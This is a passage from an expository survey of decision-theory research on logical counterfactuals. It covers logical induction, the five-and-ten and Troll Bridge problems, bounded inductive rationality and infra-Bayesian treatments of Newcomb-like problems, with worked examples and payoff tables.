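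Philosophers who want such conditionals to be informative often use *impossible worlds*, which are descriptions of how things could not be. In these worlds, a contradiction need not make everything true. Daniel Nolan defended this approach in *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997). In his best-known example, if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared. This conditional is true, and "they would have cared" is false, because the children have the same concerns in the impossible worlds most similar to ours.

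This account requires a measure of similarity between impossible worlds. Nolan suggested that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, but this does not rank the impossible worlds, which are the only ones an FDT agent compares. Suppose a program returns "cooperate" and the agent wants to evaluate "defect". In one impossible world, the function's value changes and the twin's computer prints "defect". In another, the value changes but the twin's computer still prints "cooperate". The second world preserves more physical facts, but FDT requires the first to be closer. MacAskill suspects that neither is close. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, the laws of physics, which rest on mathematics, would be so different that there might be no atoms, and therefore no boxes with money in them.

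Schwarz raises a further problem about probability. An agent that supposes its algorithm returns a different output from the actual one should presumably still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms imply that the algorithm does not return that output, and ordinary probability theory requires certainty in whatever follows from certainties. The agent's revised beliefs would therefore not be probabilities in the usual sense. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT meets the conditions of a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that justifies maximizing expected utility, but that theorem assumes coherent probabilities. Schwarz also asks how much else the agent should hold fixed when it supposes a different output, such as whether FDT still returns B′ in some unrelated problem where it actually does. If it does not, FDT might recommend an act because of its advantages in that other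 problem.

Demski replied that logical inductors provide something like probabilities without requiring certainty about every consequence. But Demski added that researchers had so far used them only to define a form of conditioning, which is closer to EDT than to an intervention.

### CDT in a deterministic world

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT partly by arguing that CDT has the same problem. A deterministic physical agent can take only one action, so a CDT agent also imagines things that cannot happen. Schwarz rejects the comparison. When we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine a world in which their decision procedure led them to take one box. The imagined action conflicts with the actual past and the laws of nature taken together, but it involves no logical contradiction.

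That conflict is enough to cause trouble for CDT, as Arif Ahmed showed in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). An agent who believes in determinism must choose between two bets on a proposition P, which states that the past was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Bet 2** | win $1 | lose $10 |

The agent can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But taking Bet 1 shows that P is false, so anyone who takes it loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1.

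A causal decision theorist could let the supposed past vary with the action, and so recommend Bet 2. This gives up the principle that the agent cannot influence the past, which was the reason for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Lewis preferred to keep the past fixed and suppose a small "miracle", a local violation of the actual laws, just before the action. That causes trouble when the agent has to bet on the laws themselves. Adam Elga sharpened the dilemma in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022). It seems that an agent who is confident of a deterministic theory and cares only about speaking the truth must say yes when asked whether the theory is true. Elga proved that no decision theory that evaluates options by supposing each one can require this answer and also always require taking both boxes in problems like Newcomb's.

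In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Melissa Fusco replied that the proof assumes the agent makes its suppositions in a similar way in both problems. Fusco argues that this need not hold, because a CDT agent's view of what its acts would bring about can change with its beliefs about what it will do. In *Causal Counterfactuals Without Miracles or Backtracking*, J. Dmitri Gallow offers a theory on which, had you chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated and the initial state of the universe would have been the same. If determinism is true, no possible world with a different choice meets both conditions, so Gallow also has to depart from the usual account of counterfactuals.

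Demski once argued that this sort of difficulty makes logical counterfactuals everyone's problem. Demski called the lack of a theory of them a "grave difficulty" that would count heavily against FDT if a rival could avoid it. But Demski thought CDT could not avoid it, because physics is mathematics and so physical counterfactuals are mathematical ones. A commenter replied that one can describe a physical system with equations, change its state by hand at some moment, and calculate what happens next. The change breaks the system's laws, but the result is well defined. Demski then withdrew the argument.

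The work on determinism gives an agent that knows its own code a consistent way to suppose a different *physical action*. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent can suppose that a small miracle occurs in its own circuits. Its machine then prints "defect" although its code returns "cooperate", the twin's machine runs normally, and the agent concludes that it should defect. If the agent instead keeps the laws and changes the past, the past must have given the machine different code or a different input, or caused it to malfunction, as the cosmic ray does in Soares and Fallenstein's objection to EDT. FDT requires the agent to suppose that its actual code returns something else on its actual input, and the agent does not suppose this in any of these cases.

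## The view that a counterfactual is a conditional expectation under logical uncertainty

On this view, "what would happen if I took the $10" means the expected utility conditional on taking the $10, calculated with probabilities that reflect how much the agent has worked out so far. An agent that knows what its code will return has to suppose an impossibility to consider doing anything else, but an agent rarely knows this while it is still deciding. A chess program, for example, has its own code in memory but can't determine which move it will pick until it has done the search. Until then, it can give every option some probability and estimate the utility it expects given each one, without contradicting anything it has established.

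This view is attractive partly because nobody has to draw a graph of logical dependence. An agent can learn that its outputs match another program's in the same way that it learns any other regularity. The view also handles approximate copies. If an opponent has matched the agent's choices 98% of the time, the agent's expectation conditional on cooperating can reflect that. The view lacked a good theory of probabilities for mathematical statements, but a strong candidate appeared in 2016.

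### A market in logical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50% on day *n*, anyone may buy or sell its share for 50 cents that day. A slow theorem prover publishes the sentences it has proved, which settles the value of more and more shares.

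The traders are algorithms that decide what to buy and sell. A trader *exploits* the market if its losses stay within some fixed limit while its potential gains grow without limit, when its holdings are valued under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market, where "efficient" means that the running time of the trader's strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that meets the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes one.

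Suppose the market kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader that sold these shares would collect 30 cents each time and pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 20 cents, and could keep doing this forever. The criterion rules this out, so if no efficient method predicts the digits, a logical inductor's prices have to approach 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the same criterion. A logical inductor learns patterns in the outputs of programs, often long before it could run them, so it can form expectations about an agent and its surroundings. It also learns its own current probabilities while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and it has conditional probabilities. A bet on B given A works like a contract that pays $1 if both are true, nothing if only A is true, and returns the buyer's money if A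 is false.

Garrabrant and colleagues did not mean their theory as a decision procedure. They describe their algorithm as impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that is are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of the computation a task needs. An agent that must choose now therefore can't tell whether its probabilities are good yet.

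### The five-and-ten problem with probabilities

The simplest agent built on a logical inductor computes the expected utility conditional on each action and takes the action with the highest. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gave this agent a new five-and-ten problem every day, in which taking the $5 has utility 0.5 and taking the $10 has utility 1. With some logical inductors, the agent settles on the $5 instead of learning to take the $10.

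Garrabrant's construction gives one trader most of the money in the market at the start. Every day, this trader bets that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and 0 if the agent takes the $10. It is rich enough to set both prices, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet is accurate, and the second is void because its condition is false. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. The logical induction criterion allows this because no other trader can profit by correcting the price of a bet that is always void.

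Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, commented that this example can be repaired by having the inductor give probability 1 to whatever it has proved. The payoff rule is easy to prove, so the inductor will then give the right value for the $10. But the example stands for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to generalize from experience. Another commenter suggested adding traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't be enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes *takes* the $10, whatever probability the market assigns to that action.

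The usual remedy is therefore exploration, in which the agent takes each action at least occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, ε is a small probability such as 1%:

```
A_n = 5    if P_n(A_n = 5)  < ε
      10   if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε
      5    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)
      10   otherwise
```

The first two lines are a probabilistic variant of the chicken rule. Whenever the agent is too sure that it won't take an action, it takes that action. The market can't reliably predict when this will happen, so the effect resembles random exploration. The rich trader's bets about the $10 now sometimes take effect, and the trader loses money on them. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

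Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent must not be able to foresee its own exploration, because it might then treat the exploratory days as a separate case and apply nothing it learned on them to its ordinary choices.

The total amount of exploration must also be infinite, as *density zero exploration*, a 2017 post that credits its idea to Garrabrant, points out. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on day *n*, it can expect to explore only once ever, and a sufficiently rich trader can absorb the loss and keep blocking a good action. With a probability of 1/*n*, the expected total is infinite while the share of exploratory days shrinks to zero. But a trader could then bet only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when the expected number of explorations is only 2. The agent therefore needs infinite exploration on every easily described infinite set of days, which is possible but takes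 more care.

### What an agent learns from its own accidents

A little uncertainty about one's own behaviour is not a substitute for exploration, as Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray case shows. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10. One time in a million, a cosmic ray strikes the agent, sends it right and does damage worth 1,000. If nothing else ever sends the agent right, its expected utility conditional on going right is 10 − 1,000 = −990. The agent therefore goes left, which is the worse path. Its conditional expectation is well defined, and it stays accurate because only agents hit by cosmic rays go right.

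Exploration solves this version of the problem. If the agent also goes right at random 1% of the time, cosmic rays account for only about one in 10,000 of its trips to the right. They lower the average payoff by about 0.1, so the agent values the right path at 9.9 and starts taking it.

However, the agent still judges an action by the unusual circumstances in which it took that action. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might profit from an occasional random theft, because the interviewer may fail to predict it or may excuse it as an anomaly. But if the applicant concludes from such thefts that stealing is a good idea, nobody will hire it.

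Garrabrant constructed a formal case with the same structure. The agent receives the amount it takes plus 100 times the probability that its own logical inductor gave to its taking the $5. (The original divides the total by 1,000, which doesn't affect the choice.) With ε at 1%, an agent that usually takes the $5 gets about 5 + 99 = 104 on an ordinary day, while one that usually takes the $10 gets about 10 + 1 = 11. But the probability is already fixed on any particular day, so whenever the agent explores, it finds that taking the $10 brings in 5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 and gets about 11.

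The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, its opponent can't predict the exploratory defections, so defecting gives the agent a higher payoff. The agent therefore learns to defect, which its opponent then learns to expect.

In these cases, an agent that follows EDT's rule behaves as CDT would recommend. A predictor that knows no more than the agent can't respond to an exploratory choice, so the agent sees no correlation between choice and prediction. A much stronger predictor that also foresees exploratory choices would restore the correlation and let the agent learn from it. The agent's behavior thus depends on how its computing power compares with the predictor's, even if the weaker and stronger predictors are equally accurate about its ordinary choices.

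Exploration can also be dangerous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski notes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. Demski prefers agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk, although their learning guarantees are weaker.

### Troll Bridge

The hardest case for this view is a problem due to Eisenstat, which Demski wrote up as *Troll Bridge*. An agent gets 10 for crossing a river by a bridge and 0 for wading across. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", giving the agent −10 instead. In the first version, a dumb reason is one that rests on inconsistent logic, so the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

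The first agent to face the troll reasons by proof. Like Soares and Fallenstein's Algorithm 1, it goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves will lead to the payoff it is considering. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent's code makes it cross only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
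3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross. From that it can prove anything about crossing, including that crossing yields 10. But a proof that crossing yields 10 makes the agent cross, and PA can prove this as well. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can carry out this argument itself.
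6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.
7. PA also proves that wading yields 0, so the agent wades.

The choice is defensible. This agent acts only on proofs, and PA can't prove its own consistency, so the agent could never have proved that the bridge was safe. But the agent is strangely certain that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure.

In the probabilistic version, the choice is wrong too. The agent gives probability 1 to anything its logic proves and 0 to anything its logic refutes, and it decides as follows:

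```
if P(cross) = 0, cross
if P(not cross) = 0, do not cross
otherwise take the action with the higher expected utility
    (if they are equal, do not cross)
```

The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. Higher expected utility can't be the reason it crossed, since it was certain of getting −10. So it must have crossed because of the first line, and the troll blows up the bridge. Thus if the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10, so the agent wades.

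An agent that weighed the risk would do better. If it gave probability *p* to the bridge blowing up, crossing would be worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below one half. But the probabilistic agent is sure that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it would refuse to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a point in an explosion.

Exploration doesn't help, since crossing at random also counts as a dumb reason. If the troll blows up the bridge on exploratory crossings, the same proof works with one more case. Demski says the argument also applies to an exploring agent built on a logical inductor, which might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, until it finds the proof and stops. The post omits the derivation for this version, so it has less support than the others.

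### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Demski thinks the reasoning is circular. The agent concludes that crossing is bad because only a malfunctioning agent would cross, but its reason for believing that only a malfunctioning agent would cross is that crossing is bad. Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move, reasoning that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the rest. A player should work out where a move leads before judging whether it is foolish.

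The agent also behaves as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. This resembles the smoking lesion, an old objection to EDT in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless in the example, but EDT seems to advise against it because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. Demski has defended EDT against that example elsewhere, but doesn't think those defences work for Troll Bridge.

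Some commenters thought the agent was right. According to one, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The bridge will then blow up, so it had better not cross. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be correct to expect an explosion, but still thought the agent shouldn't use this inference when deciding what to do.

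In the discussion, Demski conceded that, in the chess example, a player whose skill varies from day to day may reasonably take a strange move as a sign of a bad day. Demski was also willing to consider that the proof-based agent might be sane, but not the probabilistic one, because it has no independent reason to think crossing is dumb and could treat the danger as a calculated risk.

Both sides can agree that "if this agent crosses, the bridge blows up" is true of the agent in the story, since it never crosses. They disagree about whether the agent should base its decision on a conditional that is true for that reason. If it shouldn't, then conditioning on an action is not always the right way to work out what the action would cause, even when the agent is uncertain what it will do.

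One commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. Demski replied that the proof is short and a logical inductor's early beliefs are unreliable, so an agent that stopped early enough to miss the proof would often not yet know anything useful. Every version of the problem relies on the chicken rule or its probabilistic counterpart, but removing that rule would expose the agent to the much more common spurious proofs.

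### Evidential Blackmail

An older objection to conditioning, which doesn't involve self-reference, is a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail. An honest researcher's message means that either there is no scandal and the trading program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. A program that follows EDT pays.

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1984 that an agent with enough self-knowledge usually avoids this kind of error. In the smoking lesion, for example, an agent that already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Soares and Fallenstein designed Evidential Blackmail so that this defence would fail. The researcher has predicted the program's final decision and linked it to the scandal, so the link remains however well the program knows its own inclinations.

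A defender of EDT can correctly reply that, among programs that receive the message, those that pay lose less. But paying is by far the more expensive policy, because the researcher writes to a paying program 99.6% of the time and to a refusing program only 0.4% of the time.

This suggests that a better reply is to keep the conditioning and give up the updating. If the program conditions on each *policy* using its beliefs from before the message, it refuses. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats XOR Blackmail, which has the same either/or message, this way, and lists it with counterfactual mugging under updatelessness rather than under counterfactuals. The reply works for a program with a fixed prior over ordinary events such as scandals, but a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to, because its beliefs change as it does more mathematics.

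### Causal and evidential agents on the same market

One can also build a causal agent on a logical inductor. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* adds sentences to the inductor's language that state what would happen if the agent took each action. The only firm rule is that these sentences must be right about the action the agent actually takes. Otherwise, the agent's beliefs about them are unconstrained and may differ from its conditional expectations.

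This agent avoids the troll bridge problem. Even if its logic proved that crossing yields −10, it could still believe that it *would* get 10 if it crossed, and cross for that reason. The argument from Löb's theorem fails here because it requires such a proof to rule out crossing for a good reason.

The causal agent does worse at learning. Demski considers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds $1 and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the big box if the agent will take only that box. Suppose the agent mostly believes the usual causal view that taking both boxes always brings $1 more than taking one. Some traders bet instead that taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. When the agent happens to take one box and gets $10, the causal view implies that it would have got $11 by taking both. The agent didn't take both, so nothing can refute this, and the traders who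 bet on $1 probably never get their money back.

For an evidential agent, bets about an action it doesn't take are refunded. Traders who expect $10 from taking one box and $1 from taking two are right about whichever action the agent takes, so they should gain influence until the agent learns to take one box. Demski treats this comparison as unverified.

Demski also argued, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, that a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose causal expectations differ from its conditional ones. The same boxes can illustrate the argument in outline. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of taking one box. It expects $10 conditional on taking one box, but its causal estimate for that action is only $5, because it thinks the big box is as likely to be empty as full. Beforehand, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract for $9 that pays whatever the agent wins if it takes one box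 and refunds the $9 if it takes both. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $6, again only if the agent takes one box. The agent sells, because the contract is worth $5 by its causal estimate. It loses $3 if it takes one box and nothing if it takes both.

The expected loss shrinks as the action becomes less probable, so an agent that is certain to take both boxes loses nothing. Demski wasn't sure how much weight the argument deserves, because EDT is also inconsistent over time in other ways.

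*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler trap that needs only one choice. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain money, so a CDT agent thinks one of them has at least a 50% chance of being full, which gives it an expected value of at least $1.50, and buys it. But conditional on the agent buying it, the box has only a 25% chance of being full and an expected value of 75 cents.

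Demski concluded that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones in practice, but that an agent should not derive them from its conditional probabilities. In Troll Bridge, such an agent could then expect 10 from crossing, both counterfactually and conditionally. Under the supposition that its logic proves crossing is bad, the two expectations would differ, and this would block the proof. Demski offered this as a research plan and had not constructed such an agent. Doing so would require conditional bets whose prices don't change in response to a proof that the action leads to a particular outcome, which breaks with the standard definition of conditional probability.

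Demski had earlier gone further, arguing that CDT, EDT and UDT can all coincide. His argument requires the agent to be uncertain whether it is in the real world or in a predictor's simulation. In counterfactual mugging, the agent sees that a coin has landed heads, and Omega asks it for $10. If Omega predicts by simulating the agent, then when the coin lands tails, the simulated agent sees exactly the same thing. The two situations are equally likely, and paying inside the simulation causes the $100 gain. A CDT agent therefore values paying at $45, as a UDT agent does, without giving up either causal reasoning or updating.

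Each theory needs its own rule for how an agent estimates which copy of itself it is, and even then the theories don't agree exactly. Dai pointed out a problem in which a forgetful driver passes two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. UDT drives past both. A CDT driver who expects always to leave at the first opportunity is sure it is at the first exit. If it drove on, it would expect its later self to leave at the second exit and get 0, so it leaves now and gets 1. Demski no longer endorses the line of research that grew out of the argument.

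### Bounded inductive rationality

The trader that blocks the $10 relies on bets about actions the agent doesn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) prevents this by not assigning values to those actions. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the actual reward. The agent also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

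Under the theory, an agent is rational if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must justify rejecting it by following its recommendation on some occasions and keeping a running total of the rewards it got minus the rewards promised. This total, checked at the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, must fall without limit.

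Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis recommends a choice and bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the winner's recommendation. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis receives an infinite amount over time, so the agent keeps exploring because every hypothesis can eventually afford another test.

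In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of exactly $10. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's own reward estimates must therefore eventually reach $10, and since it can't keep overestimating, it must take the $10 almost always. A pessimistic hypothesis can't prevent this, however much wealth it has, because a hypothesis gains influence only by predicting a higher reward than its rivals.

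The same reasoning solves a problem that an agent able to see every logical consequence of its beliefs cannot solve. One option gives a reward of ½. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would always prefer the other option. Under the new theory, the agent learns to choose the first option because the second has given it nothing every time it chose it, and it never has to work out what the second option would have given. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends.

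They considered maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor instead, but rejected it because of the problem with untaken actions that Garrabrant had described. Making the agent randomize would help, but they didn't want rationality to require randomizing. They also proved that their kind of agent always needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it evaluates.

The theory covers only the reward in the current round, not the effect of a choice on later rounds. Its guarantees hold in the limit, so they don't show how an agent should make a single unfamiliar decision. To reject a hypothesis that keeps overestimating rewards, the agent has to keep testing it, which could be disastrous if some mistakes are irreversible.

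## The infra-Bayesian view that replaces logical counterfactuals with worst-case guarantees

The auction-based agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer learn to choose well without assigning values to the actions they don't take. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with MIRI, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, also start from learning. They ask what performance an agent can guarantee in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. They introduced their answer, *infra-Bayesianism*, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Infra-Bayesian agents make most of the choices that UDT recommends without needing a separate theory of what would follow if their program returned something else.

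### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible course of events. The usual guarantees for such agents assume that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true, which learning theorists call *realizability*. This assumption fails in the real world, which contains the agent itself and perhaps more complex agents, so no hypothesis the agent can compute will describe all of it.

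Kosoy and Appel therefore allow a hypothesis to state one regularity and leave the rest open. Their example is a stream of bits in which every other bit is a 0. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that have this property, whatever they imply about the remaining bits. In the simplest version of the theory, each hypothesis is a *credal set*, a set of distributions that includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty that one has no basis for expressing as a probability. The agent judges each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable member of the set H:

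```
π* = argmax over π in Π of  ( min over μ in H of  E_μ( u | agent follows π ) )
```

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates credal sets with bets on a ball drawn from an urn. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the ball is red, and the agent knows only that the probability of red is between 30% and 70%. The agent will pay at most $30 for this ticket and at most $30 for one that pays $100 if the ball is *not* red, although one of the two is sure to win. A Bayesian agent has to settle on a single probability. If it chose 50%, it would pay up to $50 for either ticket.

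An infra-Bayesian agent can still assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses of this kind, taking the worst case within each hypothesis and then averaging across them. According to the discussion of *Belief functions and decision theory* (2020), the resulting guarantee applies to every property the agent can learn. If the true environment has the property, a sufficiently patient agent will eventually do at least as well as it could have guaranteed had it known about the property from the start, and it doesn't need a complete description of the environment to do so.

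### An update that remembers the other branches

UDT chooses without updating on observations, but a learning agent has to update somehow. Kosoy and Appel wanted a rule that would never lead the agent away from the policy it would have chosen beforehand. They explain the difficulty with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in:

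- In Copy, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent should clearly say "tails" when the coin lands tails, since this helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. Its expected rewards before the toss then depend on what it would say if the coin landed heads:

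| Response to heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Heads"** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **"Tails"** | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best policy is to say "tails" either way. But if the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about the other branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to keep to its policy.

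Under Kosoy and Appel's rule, the agent carries forward the expected reward from the branch it has ruled out, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Adding these amounts restores the figures in the table, and the agent says "tails". After an update, each member of the set therefore consists of a measure over the histories that remain possible and a constant for the value of those that don't. The agent updates on what it sees and still acts on the policy it would have chosen in advance, as UDT requires.

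### Newcomb's problem

In an ordinary environment, an agent's rewards depend on what it does. In Newcomb's problem, they also depend on its policy, because the predictor responds to it. Kosoy and Appel turn such policy-dependent problems into ordinary ones by using a hypothesis that contains one environment for each possible prediction. An imaginary adversary called Murphy then picks the environment that is worst for the agent.

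In this setup, Murphy could pick the environment in which the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, so an agent that took only the second box would find it empty. Kosoy and Appel prevent this with the "Nirvana trick". If the agent acts against the prediction, it goes to Nirvana, a state of very high or infinite reward. Murphy minimizes the agent's reward and therefore avoids environments where the prediction is false.

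Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents a more recent version, and its fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, works through the standard examples. Gelb uses losses instead of rewards, so Murphy looks for the highest number. In Newcomb's problem, the loss is 0 if the agent gets $1,000,000 and 1 if it gets $1,000. A contradicted prediction has a loss of 0:

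| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| **Agent takes both** | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes one box. It could get $1,001,000 only by contradicting a correct prediction, so this outcome never enters the comparison.

Gelb's version builds hypotheses from *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction and adds nothing to the expected loss, so Nirvana isn't an additional state of the world. In a later note on the 2020 introduction, Appel says that the trick began as a "weird hack that happens to work" but follows from the mathematics in its most elegant form.

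This agent considers impossible cases, since one prediction in each row of the table contradicts what its program returns. But it doesn't have to work out what such a case would imply, because every contradiction has the same loss and Murphy avoids them all. It still needs a hypothesis that identifies which combinations of action and prediction are contradictory, which Gelb supplies in the examples. If a learning agent includes that hypothesis among those it considers and faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, it must learn to take one box to do nearly as well as the hypothesis guarantees.

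The same method makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor asks for the money when the coin lands heads. With Nesov's original amounts, the loss is 0 for receiving $10,000, 1 for losing $100, and about 0.99 for neither.

- If the agent would pay, a correct prediction gives a loss of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. A false one leads to a contradiction on heads and no reward on tails, for a loss of ½ × 0.99 = 0.495. The worst case is 0.5.
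- If the agent would refuse, a correct prediction gives a loss of 0.99. A false one leads to a contradiction on heads and $10,000 on tails, for a loss of 0. The worst case is 0.99.

The agent also refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail, unlike an EDT agent. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why not just combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with UDT, which already gives these answers. The reply gave realizability as the main reason not to.

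### Pseudocausality, and a problem that lacks it

The threat of a contradiction restrains Murphy only if the contradiction might occur, and it never does in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The best policy is to take only the second box on seeing it full, which earns $1,000,000. But Murphy can choose the false prediction that the agent would take both boxes. The second box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and nothing the agent does contradicts the prediction.

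The worst case for every policy is therefore an empty box. The agent takes both boxes when it sees the empty one, because $1,000 is better than nothing, and is indifferent about what it would do if the box were full. An FDT agent would get the million.

Gelb calls the missing condition *pseudocausality*. A problem satisfies it if some optimal policy differs from each inferior policy in at least one situation that can arise under that inferior policy. In the transparent problem, "take both if the second box is empty, and one if it is full" gets $1,000,000, while "always take both" gets $1,000. The first policy does not differ from the second in the required way, because an agent that always takes both only ever sees an empty box, where the two policies agree.

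Gelb proves that if a problem satisfies pseudocausality, then as the agent becomes more patient, the lowest loss it can guarantee against Murphy approaches the lowest loss possible in the original problem. Policies that are optimal against Murphy in this limit are also optimal in the original problem.

A little noise fixes the transparent problem if it is repeated enough times. Suppose that when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, she still fills the box by mistake with probability ε. An agent that takes only the full box will contradict her prediction the first time this happens. With ε at 1%, a false prediction has about a 37% chance of going uncontradicted for 100 rounds, and about a 0.004% chance for 1,000. Over enough rounds, Murphy does better to predict correctly, and taking one box becomes the best policy. In a single round, the agent remains indifferent.

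*Belief functions and decision theory* instead makes the reward in Nirvana infinite. Even an infinitesimal probability of contradicting the prediction then deters Murphy, so the method also covers the transparent problem with a perfect predictor. But the mathematics is messier, and the method doesn't work for policies that randomize. A finite reward fits better with learning theory, although it can fail when the predictor's forecast concerns very unlikely or distant situations. Gelb describes the finite version as an approximation to FDT, with the advantage that a learning agent can run it as code.

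### Theorems and a first implementation

Most of the theorems about learning are *regret bounds*, which limit how far an agent falls short of some standard while it learns. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves such bounds for agents whose models are sets of distributions. The bounds use a coefficient that measures how much reward an agent could be missing if the true model is barely distinguishable from its current estimate.

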